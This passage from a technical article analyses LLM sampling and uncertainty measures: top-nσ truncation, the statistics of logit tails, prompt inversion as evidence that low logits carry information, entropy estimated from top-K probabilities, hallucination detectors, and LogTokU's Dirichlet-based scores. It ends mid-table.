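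With σ = 1.9, a token exactly 1σ below the top has exp(−1.9), or 15%, of the top token's probability. The rule cuts any token less likely than that. If the top token has a probability of 0.60, it cuts a token with a probability of 0.08.

Top-nσ can discard tokens whose logits are far above the Gaussian bulk. In the worked example, the cutoff is 9σ above the mean, while the bulk should end at about 4.4σ. A token at 7σ would therefore be discarded, even though 128,000 random draws from the Gaussian at each step would produce a logit that high only about once in six million steps. Putting the cutoff at the edge of the bulk would take an n of about 5.6.

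The default, n = 1, is based on where top-p already cut off tokens. At a temperature of 1, the rule is equivalent to min-p with b = exp(−nσ). Tang and colleagues observed σ between about 1.8 and 2.5, so with the default n, b ranges from about 17% down to 8%.

They also derive an upper limit of 3.46 for n by assuming that the informative logits are spread evenly over some range below the maximum. An even spread of width a has a standard deviation of a/3.46, so if the informative logits' standard deviation cannot exceed σ, their range cannot exceed 3.46σ. But their standard deviation can exceed σ, because a handful of tokens barely affects the standard deviation of all 128,000 logits. Twenty informative tokens spread evenly between 5σ and 10σ above the mean would cover a range of 5σ and leave the overall σ almost unchanged. The limit therefore doesn't follow, and the rule could discard informative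 tokens at any n below it.

### What the benchmarks measure

For text generation, the rule works as claimed. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that Llama 3 8B solved in the 2025 version's experiments, with top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.1 and n = 1.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Top-nσ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| 1.5 | 66.3 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 63.7 | 75.3 |
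| 3 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 73.2 |

Top-p's performance collapses between temperatures of 1.5 and 2, about where the bulk calculation predicts. Llama 3 70B shows the same pattern, with top-nσ scoring 91.3% at a temperature of 1 and 91.9% at 4.

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, solved 78.8% with the small model and 92.1% with the large one. The preprint reported that top-nσ beat greedy decoding on all four of its datasets, though by less than a percentage point on three. The 2025 version concludes that neither consistently outperforms the other.

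In creative writing, a judge model rated top-nσ's text above greedily decoded text 55.4% of the time, even at a temperature of 10, which makes all the tokens top-nσ keeps almost equally likely. The kept tokens must often be interchangeable, but this result gives no information about the discarded ones.

Tang and colleagues also varied n, and this experiment comes closest to testing the discarded tokens. At a temperature of 3, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.5% with n = 1 to 59.4% with n = 2 and 35.6% with n = 3. In the worked example, n = 3 puts the cutoff at 7σ above the mean, so the tokens that lowered accuracy were still far outside the bell curve. Sampling them at a high temperature harmed the calculations, but the Gaussian argument gives no reason to call them random. Tang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in the 2025 version, where they note that a cutoff measured from the mean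 would have to exceed 7σ to work.

The rule's benefit can be judged separately from the theory behind it. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of samplers, covering 29 models with up to 122 billion parameters. At a temperature of 2, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model working as a coding agent fixed 62 of 100 real software issues with top-nσ and none with top-p. At a temperature of 1, most samplers performed about the same.

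Roush and colleagues then changed the other rules to choose tokens at a temperature of 1 and apply the higher temperature afterwards. With this order, min-p and p-less sampling stopped collapsing. Their long texts scored between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 10 at temperatures up to 3, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 in the usual order. Neither rule involves a Gaussian, but both now share with top-nσ a small set of tokens that temperature cannot enlarge. Across 133 combinations of settings and temperatures, the number of tokens kept predicted quality well, whichever rule had chosen them.

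In the experiments on ten models, top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, and temperature has no effect when only one candidate is left. Much of the rule's stability comes from picking the most likely token at most steps. This is good in a coding agent, but an uncertainty score computed from one token after renormalising would always be zero.

### A bell curve can be full of information

Logits may not follow the bell curve from which their randomness is inferred. Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding*, compared GPT-2's logits with two theoretical curves and found that a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, fitted better.

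The difference affects the case for two separate regions. The fitted curve had five degrees of freedom. The highest of 50,000 random draws (about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary) from such a curve would typically be around 11σ above the mean, so a top logit at 10σ would need no separate explanation. The fit used a single prompt and an old model, so it doesn't refute the Gaussian description of Llama 3, but a 10σ gap alone doesn't prove that there are two populations.

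Sorting the logits produces another regular shape. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, ranked the 2,000 highest logits at each of many steps, using ten small models from four families. At individual steps, the logits fall almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the rank:

z(r) ≈ μ − α ln r

Here r is the rank, and μ and α are the height and slope of the line, which explains more than 99% of the variation. This makes it less likely that the smooth decline Wijmans and colleagues found was a product of averaging. However, a fit over 2,000 points gives the first few so little weight that it could miss a gap there.

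A straight line can fit sorted random numbers nearly as well. When Narashiman and colleagues drew numbers from a Gaussian and sorted them, a line again explained about 99% of the variation. Sorting creates much of the regularity, whatever produced the numbers, so a regular shape is weak evidence about whether a model has learned something or the scores are noise.

The slope, by contrast, rises from about 0.2 in an untrained model to between 1.4 and 1.7 after training, so training shapes the low ranks as well as the top ones.

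All of these curves describe how scores are distributed across tokens at one step, whereas whether a token's score is random depends on how that score behaves across contexts. The heights of a town's adults also form a bell curve, but nobody's height is random, since measuring the same person twice gives the same result.

Each of a language model's logits is a weighted sum of the hidden state's D numbers, and the weights are fixed, so the same text always produces the same 128,000 logits, apart from rounding differences.

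Logits can look like pure noise in a histogram and still determine the hidden state exactly. Suppose someone fills the output matrix with random numbers from a Gaussian and then never changes it. For any hidden state, the logits across the vocabulary will form an almost perfect bell curve, because each is a sum of D random numbers weighted by the hidden state's D components. But each logit is also an exact measurement of the hidden state in one fixed direction, so any D of them, including the D lowest, give D equations in D unknowns and determine the hidden state completely.

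Real output matrices are not random, and a fixed function can still be useless if its output has no intelligible relation to its input. It takes an experiment to find out whether the low logits reflect the context in a usable way.

### What the tail contains

For an initial test in *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word near the beginning of each with a close synonym, and compared Llama 2 7B's next-token distributions for the two versions at later and later positions. They measured the difference with KL divergence and Hamming distance. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so likely tokens dominate it. Hamming distance counts how many binary digits differ when the probabilities are stored as 16-bit numbers, which gives every token equal weight.

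Far from the replaced word, KL divergence fell almost to zero, but many of the binary digits still differed. The choice of synonym still affected the probabilities of unlikely tokens after its effect on the likely ones had almost disappeared. This result alone shows only that the low probabilities are sensitive to earlier words. Hamming distance gives the last digit of a tiny number the same weight as any other digit, and a function that scrambled its input would also produce many differing digits.

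Prompt reconstruction is stronger evidence that low logits are not random. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the next-token distributions that a language model produced for them. It exactly recovered 27% of held-out prompts from the distributions of Llama 2 7B. This would be impossible if the distributions contained only a few likely continuations and random scores for all other tokens.

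In a smaller version of the experiment, they trained and tested the second model with only the K most likely tokens. The scores below measure how much of the prompt's wording the second model recovered. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, and token F1 counts matching tokens. Both have a maximum of 100.

| Tokens kept | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
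| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| All 32,000 | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but leaving out the other 31,000 cut the BLEU score by almost half, so those tokens were not negligible for this task.

In a further test, Morris and colleagues gave a model trained on full distributions only parts of them. The likelier tokens still helped most, and the least likely ones were only slightly more useful than the same number chosen at random. Reconstruction stayed poor until almost the whole distribution was included, perhaps partly because the model had never seen incomplete inputs in training.

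A later experiment supports this reading. Because of the softmax bottleneck, the vector of logits lies in a D-dimensional space. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* proves that the differences between the log-probabilities of a suitable set of D + 1 tokens preserve all the information in the hidden state. In practice, a random set of slightly more than D tokens worked best.

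With a reconstruction model trained on a random set of tokens, the exact recovery rate for Llama 2 7B from a single step was 27.0%, compared with 26.6% for the earlier method, which used the whole vocabulary. Because the set was random, nearly all of its tokens were in the tail at any given step. A large enough set of unlikely tokens, chosen without regard to rank, was therefore sufficient to match the earlier method.

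The same structure limits what the tail can add. Both head and tail come from one hidden state, so anyone who keeps enough exact logits and knows the output matrix can in principle calculate the rest. For a model the size of Llama 2 7B, 10,000 logits should be more than enough. The lower scores at 10,000 in the table therefore partly reflect how hard the information was to use, not only how much was missing.

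Uncertainty measures, however, often keep only ten or a hundred logits. In the largest Llama 3 model, the hidden state has D = 16,384 dimensions and each logit gives one equation, so a hundred logits leave nearly all of it undetermined. The discarded logits therefore contain information that cannot be recovered from the kept ones.

### Context is not correctness

If the tail encodes the prompt, its logits are not random. But an uncertainty measure needs information about whether the model's answer is right, and the prompt's wording may have little to do with that. Whoever computes the uncertainty score usually has the prompt already, so they don't need to recover it from the tail.

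Studies of logit shape provide little evidence on this narrower question. Tang and colleagues expected the standard deviation of the logits to rise when the model was unsure. They tracked it through 60 tokens of one AQuA answer and found no strong relationship with confidence, which they judged by the number of tokens within one standard deviation of the top logit. They concluded that the distribution of noisy tokens appears to be statistically independent of the distribution of informative tokens. One answer is too little to establish this. Even if it were true, the low-probability tokens could still be useful, because any signal in them would be information that the informative tokens don't provide.

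Narashiman and colleagues used far more data, about 20,000 positions in each of ten books. They found that a steeper slope correlated with lower entropy (−0.33), partly because a steeper decline itself concentrates the probability. The slope's correlation with the model's loss on the next word was −0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in loss. They fitted the slope to the top 2,000 tokens, nearly all of which a top-50 rule would discard, but they did not test whether the slope adds information beyond the top 50.

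Tang and colleagues report in a preprint that the top logit was more standard deviations above the mean when the model had fewer plausible continuations. This suggests that the distance might be a stronger signal of the model's uncertainty. A top logit is meaningful only relative to other logits, and this measure compares it with the bulk of them.

The 2025 version also warns, without giving measurements, that when a model fine-tuned for one domain is given unfamiliar data, top-nσ will amplify the model's biases because the background noise is stronger. If the background does grow on unfamiliar inputs, its size is evidence that an input is unfamiliar to the model, and a program that removes the background before measuring uncertainty loses that evidence.

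## Estimating entropy from the top K probabilities

Many programs that measure uncertainty never receive the low logits, because commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for at most a few of the most likely tokens at each step. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's limit at the time as 20 tokens per step. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) also treats 20 as the most that commercial interfaces offer. If an interface returns no probabilities, a developer has to infer uncertainty from the text alone, for example by comparing several answers to the same question.

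Saving storage is the other reason for keeping only the top K probabilities. At two bytes per number, the full distribution for one step of Llama 3 takes 257 kilobytes, and a 32,768-token output would take 8.4 gigabytes. The top 20 take roughly a hundred bytes per step. People who run a model themselves can avoid this tradeoff by computing the full entropy at each step, while all the logits are in memory, and storing only that number.

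The probabilities on a top-K list normally come from the softmax over the whole vocabulary, so they add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the tail mass ε. A developer with the top 20 probabilities can therefore calculate ε, but doesn't know how many tokens it is spread across.

### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the partial sum, S. It uses the ordinary entropy formula and stops after K tokens:

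S = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over the head

Moslonka and colleagues and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro both use it, although the first group measures in bits (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

The renormalised entropy, H(head), is the entropy of the top K probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) and *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* use it.

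The third option assigns the whole tail mass ε to one artificial token, called a tail bucket. The resulting distribution has entropy S − ε ln ε. Some methods for training one model on another's truncated probabilities also use a tail bucket.

The table shows the results of all three for the four-token example and for the more lightly smoothed context from earlier, in which the four leading tokens have the same proportions but the tail holds 0.5% of the probability instead of 5%.

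| Quantity, in nats | Tail of 5% | Tail of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sum | 1.150 | 1.158 |
| Renormalised entropy | 1.159 | 1.159 |
| Entropy with a tail bucket | 1.299 | 1.185 |
| Full entropy | 1.875 | 1.242 |

All three estimates are too low, and they rank the two contexts differently. The renormalised entropy is the same for both. The partial sum puts them in the wrong order because a larger tail leaves less probability for the head, and scaling down the head's probabilities lowers the partial sum whenever the head's renormalised entropy is above 1 nat. Only the tail bucket gets the order right, but it gives a difference of 0.11 nats when the true difference is 0.63.

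The tail bucket isn't always the best choice. If all 100,000 tokens were equally likely, the full entropy would be 11.5 nats. The top 20 would hold 0.02% of the probability, so both the partial sum and the tail-bucket entropy would be below 0.003 nats, and the model would look almost certain. The renormalised entropy would be ln 20, or 3.0 nats. This is far too low, but it is the maximum for K = 20, so it still indicates high uncertainty.

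The renormalised entropy, H(head), is exactly right for a top-K sampler, because the sampler draws from the renormalised head. *Fine-Tuned Language Models*, for example, studies the variety of text that models generate with K = 100, and measures entropy over the same 100 tokens. H(head) is an estimate, with an error, only when someone uses it to measure the uncertainty of the model's full distribution.

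### What a top-K list leaves undetermined

The full entropy splits into a part that the list determines and a part that it doesn't. Imagine drawing a token in two stages. The first stage chooses the head, with probability 1 − ε, or the tail, with probability ε. The second stage picks a token within the chosen group. A head token's overall probability is 1 − ε times its renormalised probability, so its surprisal is −ln(1 − ε) plus its surprisal within the head. The same holds in the tail, with ε in place of 1 − ε. Averaging over all tokens gives

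H = H₂(ε) + (1 − ε) H(head) + ε H(tail)

where H(tail) is the entropy of the tail after renormalising it, and H₂ is the entropy of the two-way choice in the first stage:

H₂(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

For the four-token example, the three terms are 0.20, 1.10 and 0.58 nats, for a total of 1.88. The first two add up to the tail-bucket entropy, and anyone with the top-K list can compute them. The third depends on how probability is spread within the tail, which the list doesn't show.

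In the example, 99,996 tokens share the tail's 5% of the probability equally and supply 39% of the entropy. If a single token held that 5% instead, the top-four list would be the same, but H(tail) would be zero and the full entropy would be 1.30 nats.

H(tail) is between zero and ln(V − K), and it reaches the maximum when all the tail tokens are equally likely. The full entropy is therefore at least the tail-bucket entropy and exceeds it by at most ε ln(V − K). With a vocabulary of 100,000, each percentage point of tail mass widens this range by about 0.12 nats. If the ranges for two steps don't overlap, the top K probabilities are enough to determine which step has the higher entropy.

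The probability of the last token on the list can also raise the lower limit. No tail token can be more likely than that one, so a heavy tail must contain several tokens. Entropy is lowest when the tail is packed into as few tokens as this rule allows. At a temperature of 1.2, the example's tail holds 0.324 and its fourth token 0.070, so at least five tokens must share the tail. This raises the lower limit from 1.46 to 1.97 nats and leaves the upper limit at 5.19.

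Moslonka and colleagues use a much smaller upper limit. Their sampler could draw only from the top 50 tokens, so with K = 15 they spread the missing probability over the other 35 instead of the rest of a 131,072-token vocabulary. This lowers the largest possible H(tail) from 11.8 nats to 3.6. The smaller limit is reasonable for describing what the sampler might do, but it doesn't limit the entropy of the model's own distribution, which gives some probability to tokens after the fiftieth.

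### The bias of the renormalised estimate

Subtracting H(head) from both sides of the decomposition gives the exact error of the renormalised estimate:

H − H(head) = H₂(ε) + ε (H(tail) − H(head))

*AdaKP* (Meng, Zhao and Run, 2026) uses this identity to bound the error. Since H(tail) is at most ln V and H(head) is at least zero, the error is at most ε ln V + H₂(ε). For the four-token example, the bound is 0.77 nats and the actual error is 0.72. They are close because the tail's probability is spread evenly. If one token held the whole 5%, the bound would still be 0.77 nats, but the error would be 0.14.

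They also prove that the error can't be negative when ε is at most 1/K. They say the renormalised entropy could exceed the full entropy when the tail is much larger, and give an example with K nearly equal tokens in the head and one heavy token in the tail.

That example can't occur with a true top-K list, because a token with such high probability would be in the list. The error is zero or positive for every ε, because renormalising moves probability from tail tokens to tokens that were already at least as likely. This makes the distribution less even and lowers its entropy.

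The renormalised entropy can exceed the true entropy only if the list leaves out a likely token. Suppose a faulty program dropped a token with a probability of 0.90 and kept four with 0.025 each. The renormalised entropy would be 1.39 nats, and the true entropy would be 0.46 nats.

Meng and colleagues warn that their bound does not guarantee correct rankings. With 5% of the probability in the tail and a vocabulary of about 150,000, the term ε ln V alone is about 0.6 nats, which is larger than the typical differences between the entropies they want to rank. Renormalising can therefore reverse an order. The four-token example has a renormalised entropy of 1.16 nats and a full entropy of 1.88. If a second step has four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each and an empty tail, both of its entropies are 1.39 nats. The second step looks more uncertain after renormalisation, but its full entropy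 is lower.

### How much probability real lists miss

These errors depend mostly on the missing mass, ε. Moslonka and colleagues measured ε over 180,000 tokens that Mistral-Small-3.1-24B generated at a temperature of 1. With K = 10, its median was below 0.0001. At that level, the renormalised entropy is at most about 0.002 nats too low, which is negligible.

Across the 12 models Shapiro and colleagues measured, the most likely token held 57–65% of the probability, the top 10 held 93–99%, and the top 20 held 95–99.7%. They conclude that entropies computed from the top 20 tokens closely approximate those computed from the full vocabulary.

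The approximation is close for the best of the 12 models. With 0.3% of the probability in the tail and a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, the error is at most 0.06 nats. With 5% in the tail, the bound rises to 0.79 nats, and the four-token example shows that a tail with evenly spread probability can bring the error close to it. When the top K tokens hold 95% of the probability, the approximation is therefore close only if a modest number of other tokens hold most of the remaining 5%.

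The two measurements of the mass outside the top 10 don't necessarily conflict, because they use different models and different statistics. One is a median below 0.01%, and the other is an average between 1% and 7%. A median doesn't reflect how heavy the tail is in the heavier half of steps. If nine steps in ten had almost no tail and the tenth had a tail of 30%, the median would be close to zero and the average would be 3%. The error would then be concentrated at the steps where the model spreads its probability most widely, which are the steps an uncertainty measure is supposed to find.

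### Detecting errors from short lists

An entropy estimate can help predict whether an answer is wrong even if the estimate is far from the true entropy. Several groups have used only top-K probabilities to build detectors for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

Moslonka and colleagues start with a simple score, the entropy production rate, which is the partial sum over the top 15 probabilities at each token, averaged over the answer. They tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. Another model labeled each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 95.7% of 1,333 checked cases. The score's AUROC was between 74.6% and 81.4%. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten answers to the same question, takes far more computation but had a lower AUROC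 on three of the four models.

At each step, the token at rank k, with probability p, contributes −p ln p to the partial sum. A weighted version of the score, trained by logistic regression on labelled TriviaQA answers, gives each rank its own coefficient. It also includes each rank's largest contribution anywhere in the answer, because a single moment of high uncertainty can mark a false statement in an otherwise confident answer. This version raised the AUROC to between 82.0% and 85.8%.

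The same trained score reached only 64.8–73.2% on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. It worked better for detecting missing information. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had models answer them with and without the relevant pages. The score separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 81.8–93.6%.

The weighted score is no longer an estimate of entropy, since its coefficients can be negative. The regression fits the coefficients to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a constant bias in the entropy does no harm. For one of the models, Falcon-3-10B, the AUROC stopped improving when K reached about 8 to 10.

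HALT, Shapiro and colleagues' detector, drops the averaging. It treats the top 20 log-probabilities as a series across tokens and feeds them to a small neural network along with five derived quantities, including the renormalised top-20 entropy and the entropy of the alternatives after removing the token that the text contains. Shapiro and colleagues train the network on about 60,000 existing labelled responses. To get the probabilities, they pass each response through the model and record what it predicts at every position.

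With log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT had an overall F1 of 0.670. F1 balances false alarms against missed errors and has a maximum of 1. The best detector that used only summary statistics for each response scored 0.430. Much of the useful signal is therefore in how the probabilities change over the response. Response length doesn't explain the result, since predicting errors from length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT.

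Shapiro and colleagues also varied K:

| K | Share of probability held, 12 models | HALT's overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 15 | 94–99% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

They say that performance levels off near K = 20, but the table doesn't show this. The gain from 15 to 20 is larger than the gain from 10 to 15, though both are small enough to be chance, because the scores for individual task categories are uncertain by at least 0.04. They tried nothing above 20, on the grounds that further tokens hold very little probability, which is the argument from smallness again. These results and the plateau that Moslonka and colleagues found show that ten tokens capture most of what these detectors can use, but not that later tokens are useless.

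### Tests against the full vocabulary

Two groups compared a top-K score with the full-vocabulary version. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compute partial-sum entropies from the top 20 tokens and summarise each answer with statistics such as their mean, maximum and total. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, they recomputed every statistic from the whole vocabulary and compared how well the two versions separated right from wrong answers on two sets of mathematics problems and one that mixes mathematics with physics.

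The typical change in AUROC was 0.002. It was below 0.01 for the mean, the maximum and every other measure of level or spread. AUROC changed by as much as 0.02 or 0.03 only for skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the entropy's distribution over the answer, and they worked better with the truncated list.

This is the most direct evidence that a detector based on entropy can work without the tail. But it covers only one model and only mathematics and physics problems. In mathematics, most steps leave the model little choice of token. *Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that the average uncertainty of three instruction-tuned models was equivalent to choosing among 1.2 to 1.5 equally likely tokens in mathematics, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 in story writing.

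The other comparison comes from engineering design. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write code for three-dimensional objects shown in pictures. For each of 100 objects, they generated up to 128 programs and picked the one with the lowest entropy near its end. They scored the chosen program from 0 to 1 by how much its shape overlapped with the correct one.

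| Programs to choose from | Random choice | Lowest full entropy | Lowest top-10 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.393 |
| 16 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.419 |
| 64 | 0.391 | 0.448 | 0.456 |
| 128 | 0.388 | 0.472 | 0.463 |

Neither version was consistently better, and they differed by less than the variation between repeated trials, which was about 0.04. With 128 programs to choose from, the best one scored 0.881 on average, so both versions missed most of the possible improvement.

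Both comparisons change only which tokens are included in the entropy. Entropy weights each token by its probability, which limits the influence of the tail. Their results therefore don't apply to scores such as self-certainty, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. They also don't rule out that a different summary of the tail would help, since the full entropy combines the contributions of all tokens into one number.

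Memoli Buffa and Del Corro mainly use their statistics to estimate a model's accuracy on a whole category of tasks. They trained a predictor on a model's labelled answers to an easy and a hard set of problems, then used it to estimate the same model's accuracy on eight other sets in mathematics and science. Across nine models, the average error was between 3 and 15 percentage points. Estimates for a category were often accurate even where the predictor could barely separate individual right answers from wrong ones, because its errors cancelled out in the average.

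The method was less reliable for open-ended conversation. Another language model rated responses in 11 categories of real user requests, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried to predict the average rating for each category. The predictions followed the ratings closely for four models, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. They don't know why the models differ. The truncated list could be part of the reason, because open-ended text has more steps with many good continuations. However, they compared the truncated list with the full vocabulary only for mathematics and physics problems.

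### When a ranking survives

An error leaves the ranking of steps unchanged if it is the same at every step or if it grows with the estimate. Real distributions may often come close to the second case. Narashiman and colleagues found that the sorted logits at a step fall almost linearly with the logarithm of their rank. If the relationship were exactly linear, its slope alone would determine both how evenly probability is spread among the top K tokens and how much lies outside them. A flatter slope would raise both the renormalised entropy and the full entropy.

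The table gives results for three slopes, assuming an exact line over 100,000 tokens and a list of the top 20. Narashiman and colleagues measured average slopes between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained models.

| Slope | Tail mass | Full entropy | Renormalised | Tail bucket | Partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 8% | 2.35 | 1.72 | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| 1.4 | 23% | 3.78 | 2.08 | 2.14 | 1.80 |
| 1.2 | 44% | 5.56 | 2.31 | 1.98 | 1.62 |

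As the slope falls from 1.7 to 1.4, all three estimators rise with the full entropy, so a detector that only ranks these two steps by uncertainty could use any of them. But the estimators' absolute values are badly wrong, and so are the differences between steps. The full entropy rises by 1.43 nats, while the renormalised entropy rises by only 0.36.

When the slope drops from 1.7 to 1.2, the full entropy more than doubles, but the partial sum falls. The tail-bucket entropy also starts to fall. The renormalised entropy still rises with the full entropy, but it is approaching its maximum of 3.0 nats, so further increases in uncertainty barely change it.

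High temperature produces this situation. Dividing the logits by T divides the slope by T, so a step with a slope of 1.7 has a slope of about 1.4 at T = 1.2 and about 1.2 at T = 1.4. The four-token example is more extreme because its tail probability is spread evenly. Raising its temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the full entropy from 1.88 to 5.19 nats, but the renormalised entropy of the top four rises only from 1.16 to 1.22, and the partial sum falls from 1.15 to 1.09.

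Existing temperature experiments don't test for this problem because they didn't go above a temperature of 1. Moslonka and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC for one model by less than a percentage point. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1 and found that the same statistics remained the best. Moslonka and colleagues also explain that common interfaces return log-probabilities computed at a temperature of 1, whatever the sampling temperature. Raising the sampling temperature therefore changes which tokens end up in the text but doesn't flatten the distributions used to calculate entropy. Developers do flatten them if they divide the logits by a high temperature before calculating entropy.

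Open-ended steps can have heavy tails at any temperature. Suppose 10,000 tokens are equally likely to begin a story. The full entropy is 9.2 nats, but the partial sum over the top 20 tokens is only 0.02. That is lower than the 0.06 at a step where the model gives one token 99% probability and another 1%. Averaging over a long answer will dilute the error from a few such open-ended steps, but it won't help when comparing answers that contain different numbers of them, such as a story and a calculation.

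Comparing different models is riskier than comparing one model's answers, because models differ in typical tail mass and vocabulary size. If two models use Llama 3's vocabulary, and one has 0.3% of its probability outside the top 20 tokens while the other has 5%, their renormalised entropies could be too low by up to 0.06 and 0.79 nats respectively. The second model could therefore be more uncertain than the first even if its estimate were half a nat lower.

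*Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares three models in this way before and after instruction tuning, on four tasks with 100 prompts each and 100 generated texts per prompt. The measured reductions in uncertainty were generally larger with K = 5,000 than with K = 100. This would be expected if the untuned models put more probability outside the top 100 tokens than the tuned models do, because K = 100 then leaves out more of the untuned models' entropy.

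Computing entropy over the full vocabulary would remove the truncation error, but one threshold still wouldn't suit every model. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's experiments, an answer's mean entropy separated right from wrong solutions on one set of math problems with an AUROC of 0.88 for Qwen3 4B and 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B. Shapiro and colleagues train a separate detector for each model, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining theirs whenever the settings for running the model change.

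## Treating the top K logits as evidence

A single tail token hardly affects entropy, because entropy weights tokens by their probability. LogTokU, Ma and colleagues' method, uses the logits directly. In the four-token example, each tail token has a logit of 6.2 and the leading token has a logit of 20, so a tail token counts almost a third as much as the leading token. The choice of K therefore affects LogTokU far more than it affects entropy.

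### Several good answers or none

Ma and colleagues begin with two questions for Llama 2. When asked to name a president, the model gave the most likely token for the name a probability of only 0.377, because Barack Obama, Abraham Lincoln and many others are correct answers. When asked about the future of the universe, it gave a single hypothesis a high probability. A score based on the top probability would therefore rate the answer to an unsolved physics problem as more reliable than a correct answer about presidents.

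Training can split probability between right answers. If one training example continues a prompt with "Barack" and another continues the same prompt with "George", each example raises the probability of its own token and lowers that of the other. Two equally common right answers can't both have a probability above 0.5. This is a sound objection to using the top probability as a measure of confidence.

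Ma and colleagues also claim that softmax discards the amount of evidence behind an answer. They imagine one model that saw a question three times in training, with the answers a, b and c, and another that saw it 3,000 times with the same three answers. Both models could give the same probabilities, but Ma and colleagues expect the second to have higher logits. They call the height of the logits the strength of the evidence.

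### From logits to a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution can express this difference. It is a distribution over probability vectors, which are complete lists of probabilities such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It has one positive parameter α for each outcome, which behaves roughly like a count of observations. The expected probability of outcome k is α(k)/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) calls α₀ the total evidence. The parameters (1, 1, 1) and (1000, 1000, 1000) both give each outcome an expected probability of one third, but the first set makes every probability vector equally plausible, while the second makes only vectors close to a third each plausible.

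LogTokU adapts evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output these parameters. Ma and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and use its K highest logits as the parameters. They then compute two scores from these logits.

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the expected entropy. If one drew many probability vectors from the Dirichlet distribution and averaged their entropies, the result would approach

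AU = −Σ (α(k)/α₀) × (ψ(α(k) + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. For logits around 20, AU is therefore close to the entropy obtained by dividing each of the K logits by their sum and treating the results as probabilities.

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is

EU = K / Σ (α(k) + 1)

This simplifies to 1/(m + 1), where m is the average of the top K logits, so EU depends only on that average.

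Together the scores define four quadrants, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with a medical conversation.

| AU | EU | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model lacks knowledge and has no favourite | Recommending chromium to people with diabetes |
| Low | High | The model lacks knowledge but one token stands out | Repeating a drug name from earlier in the answer |
| Low | Low | The model is sure of one token | The fixed phrase "has been" |
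| High | Low | The model has learned several good continuations | A comma that many other words could replace |

They define a token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU), which is lowest when both scores are high. An entropy score would mark the comma as uncertain, even though the comma doesn't matter. The comma's low EU is supposed to prevent that false alarm without a separate method for deciding which words matter.

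### The Dirichlet distribution and the model's own probabilities

The logit pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28) both correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. EU is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second, so EU distinguishes them, as intended.

AU is harder to interpret. It is about 0.68 nats for both pairs, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two tokens, whereas the softmax entropy is only 0.37. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters 20 and 18 gives the first token an expected probability of 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The softmax probability is 0.88, more than four standard deviations higher.

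The mismatch arises because softmax depends on the differences between logits, while the Dirichlet average depends on their ratios. Under softmax, a token with a logit of 2 is 66 million times less likely than one with a logit of 20, so the softmax entropy of that pair is practically zero, but AU is still 0.28. Exponentiating the logits before using them as parameters would make the two averages agree, but the pair (20, 18) would then represent about 550 million observations.

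### What K changes

The average of the top K logits falls as K grows, so EU rises. The table shows both scores for the four-token example, with the renormalised entropy for comparison. AU can approach but not exceed ln K, the entropy of K equally likely tokens.

| K | EU | AU | ln K | Renormalised entropy |
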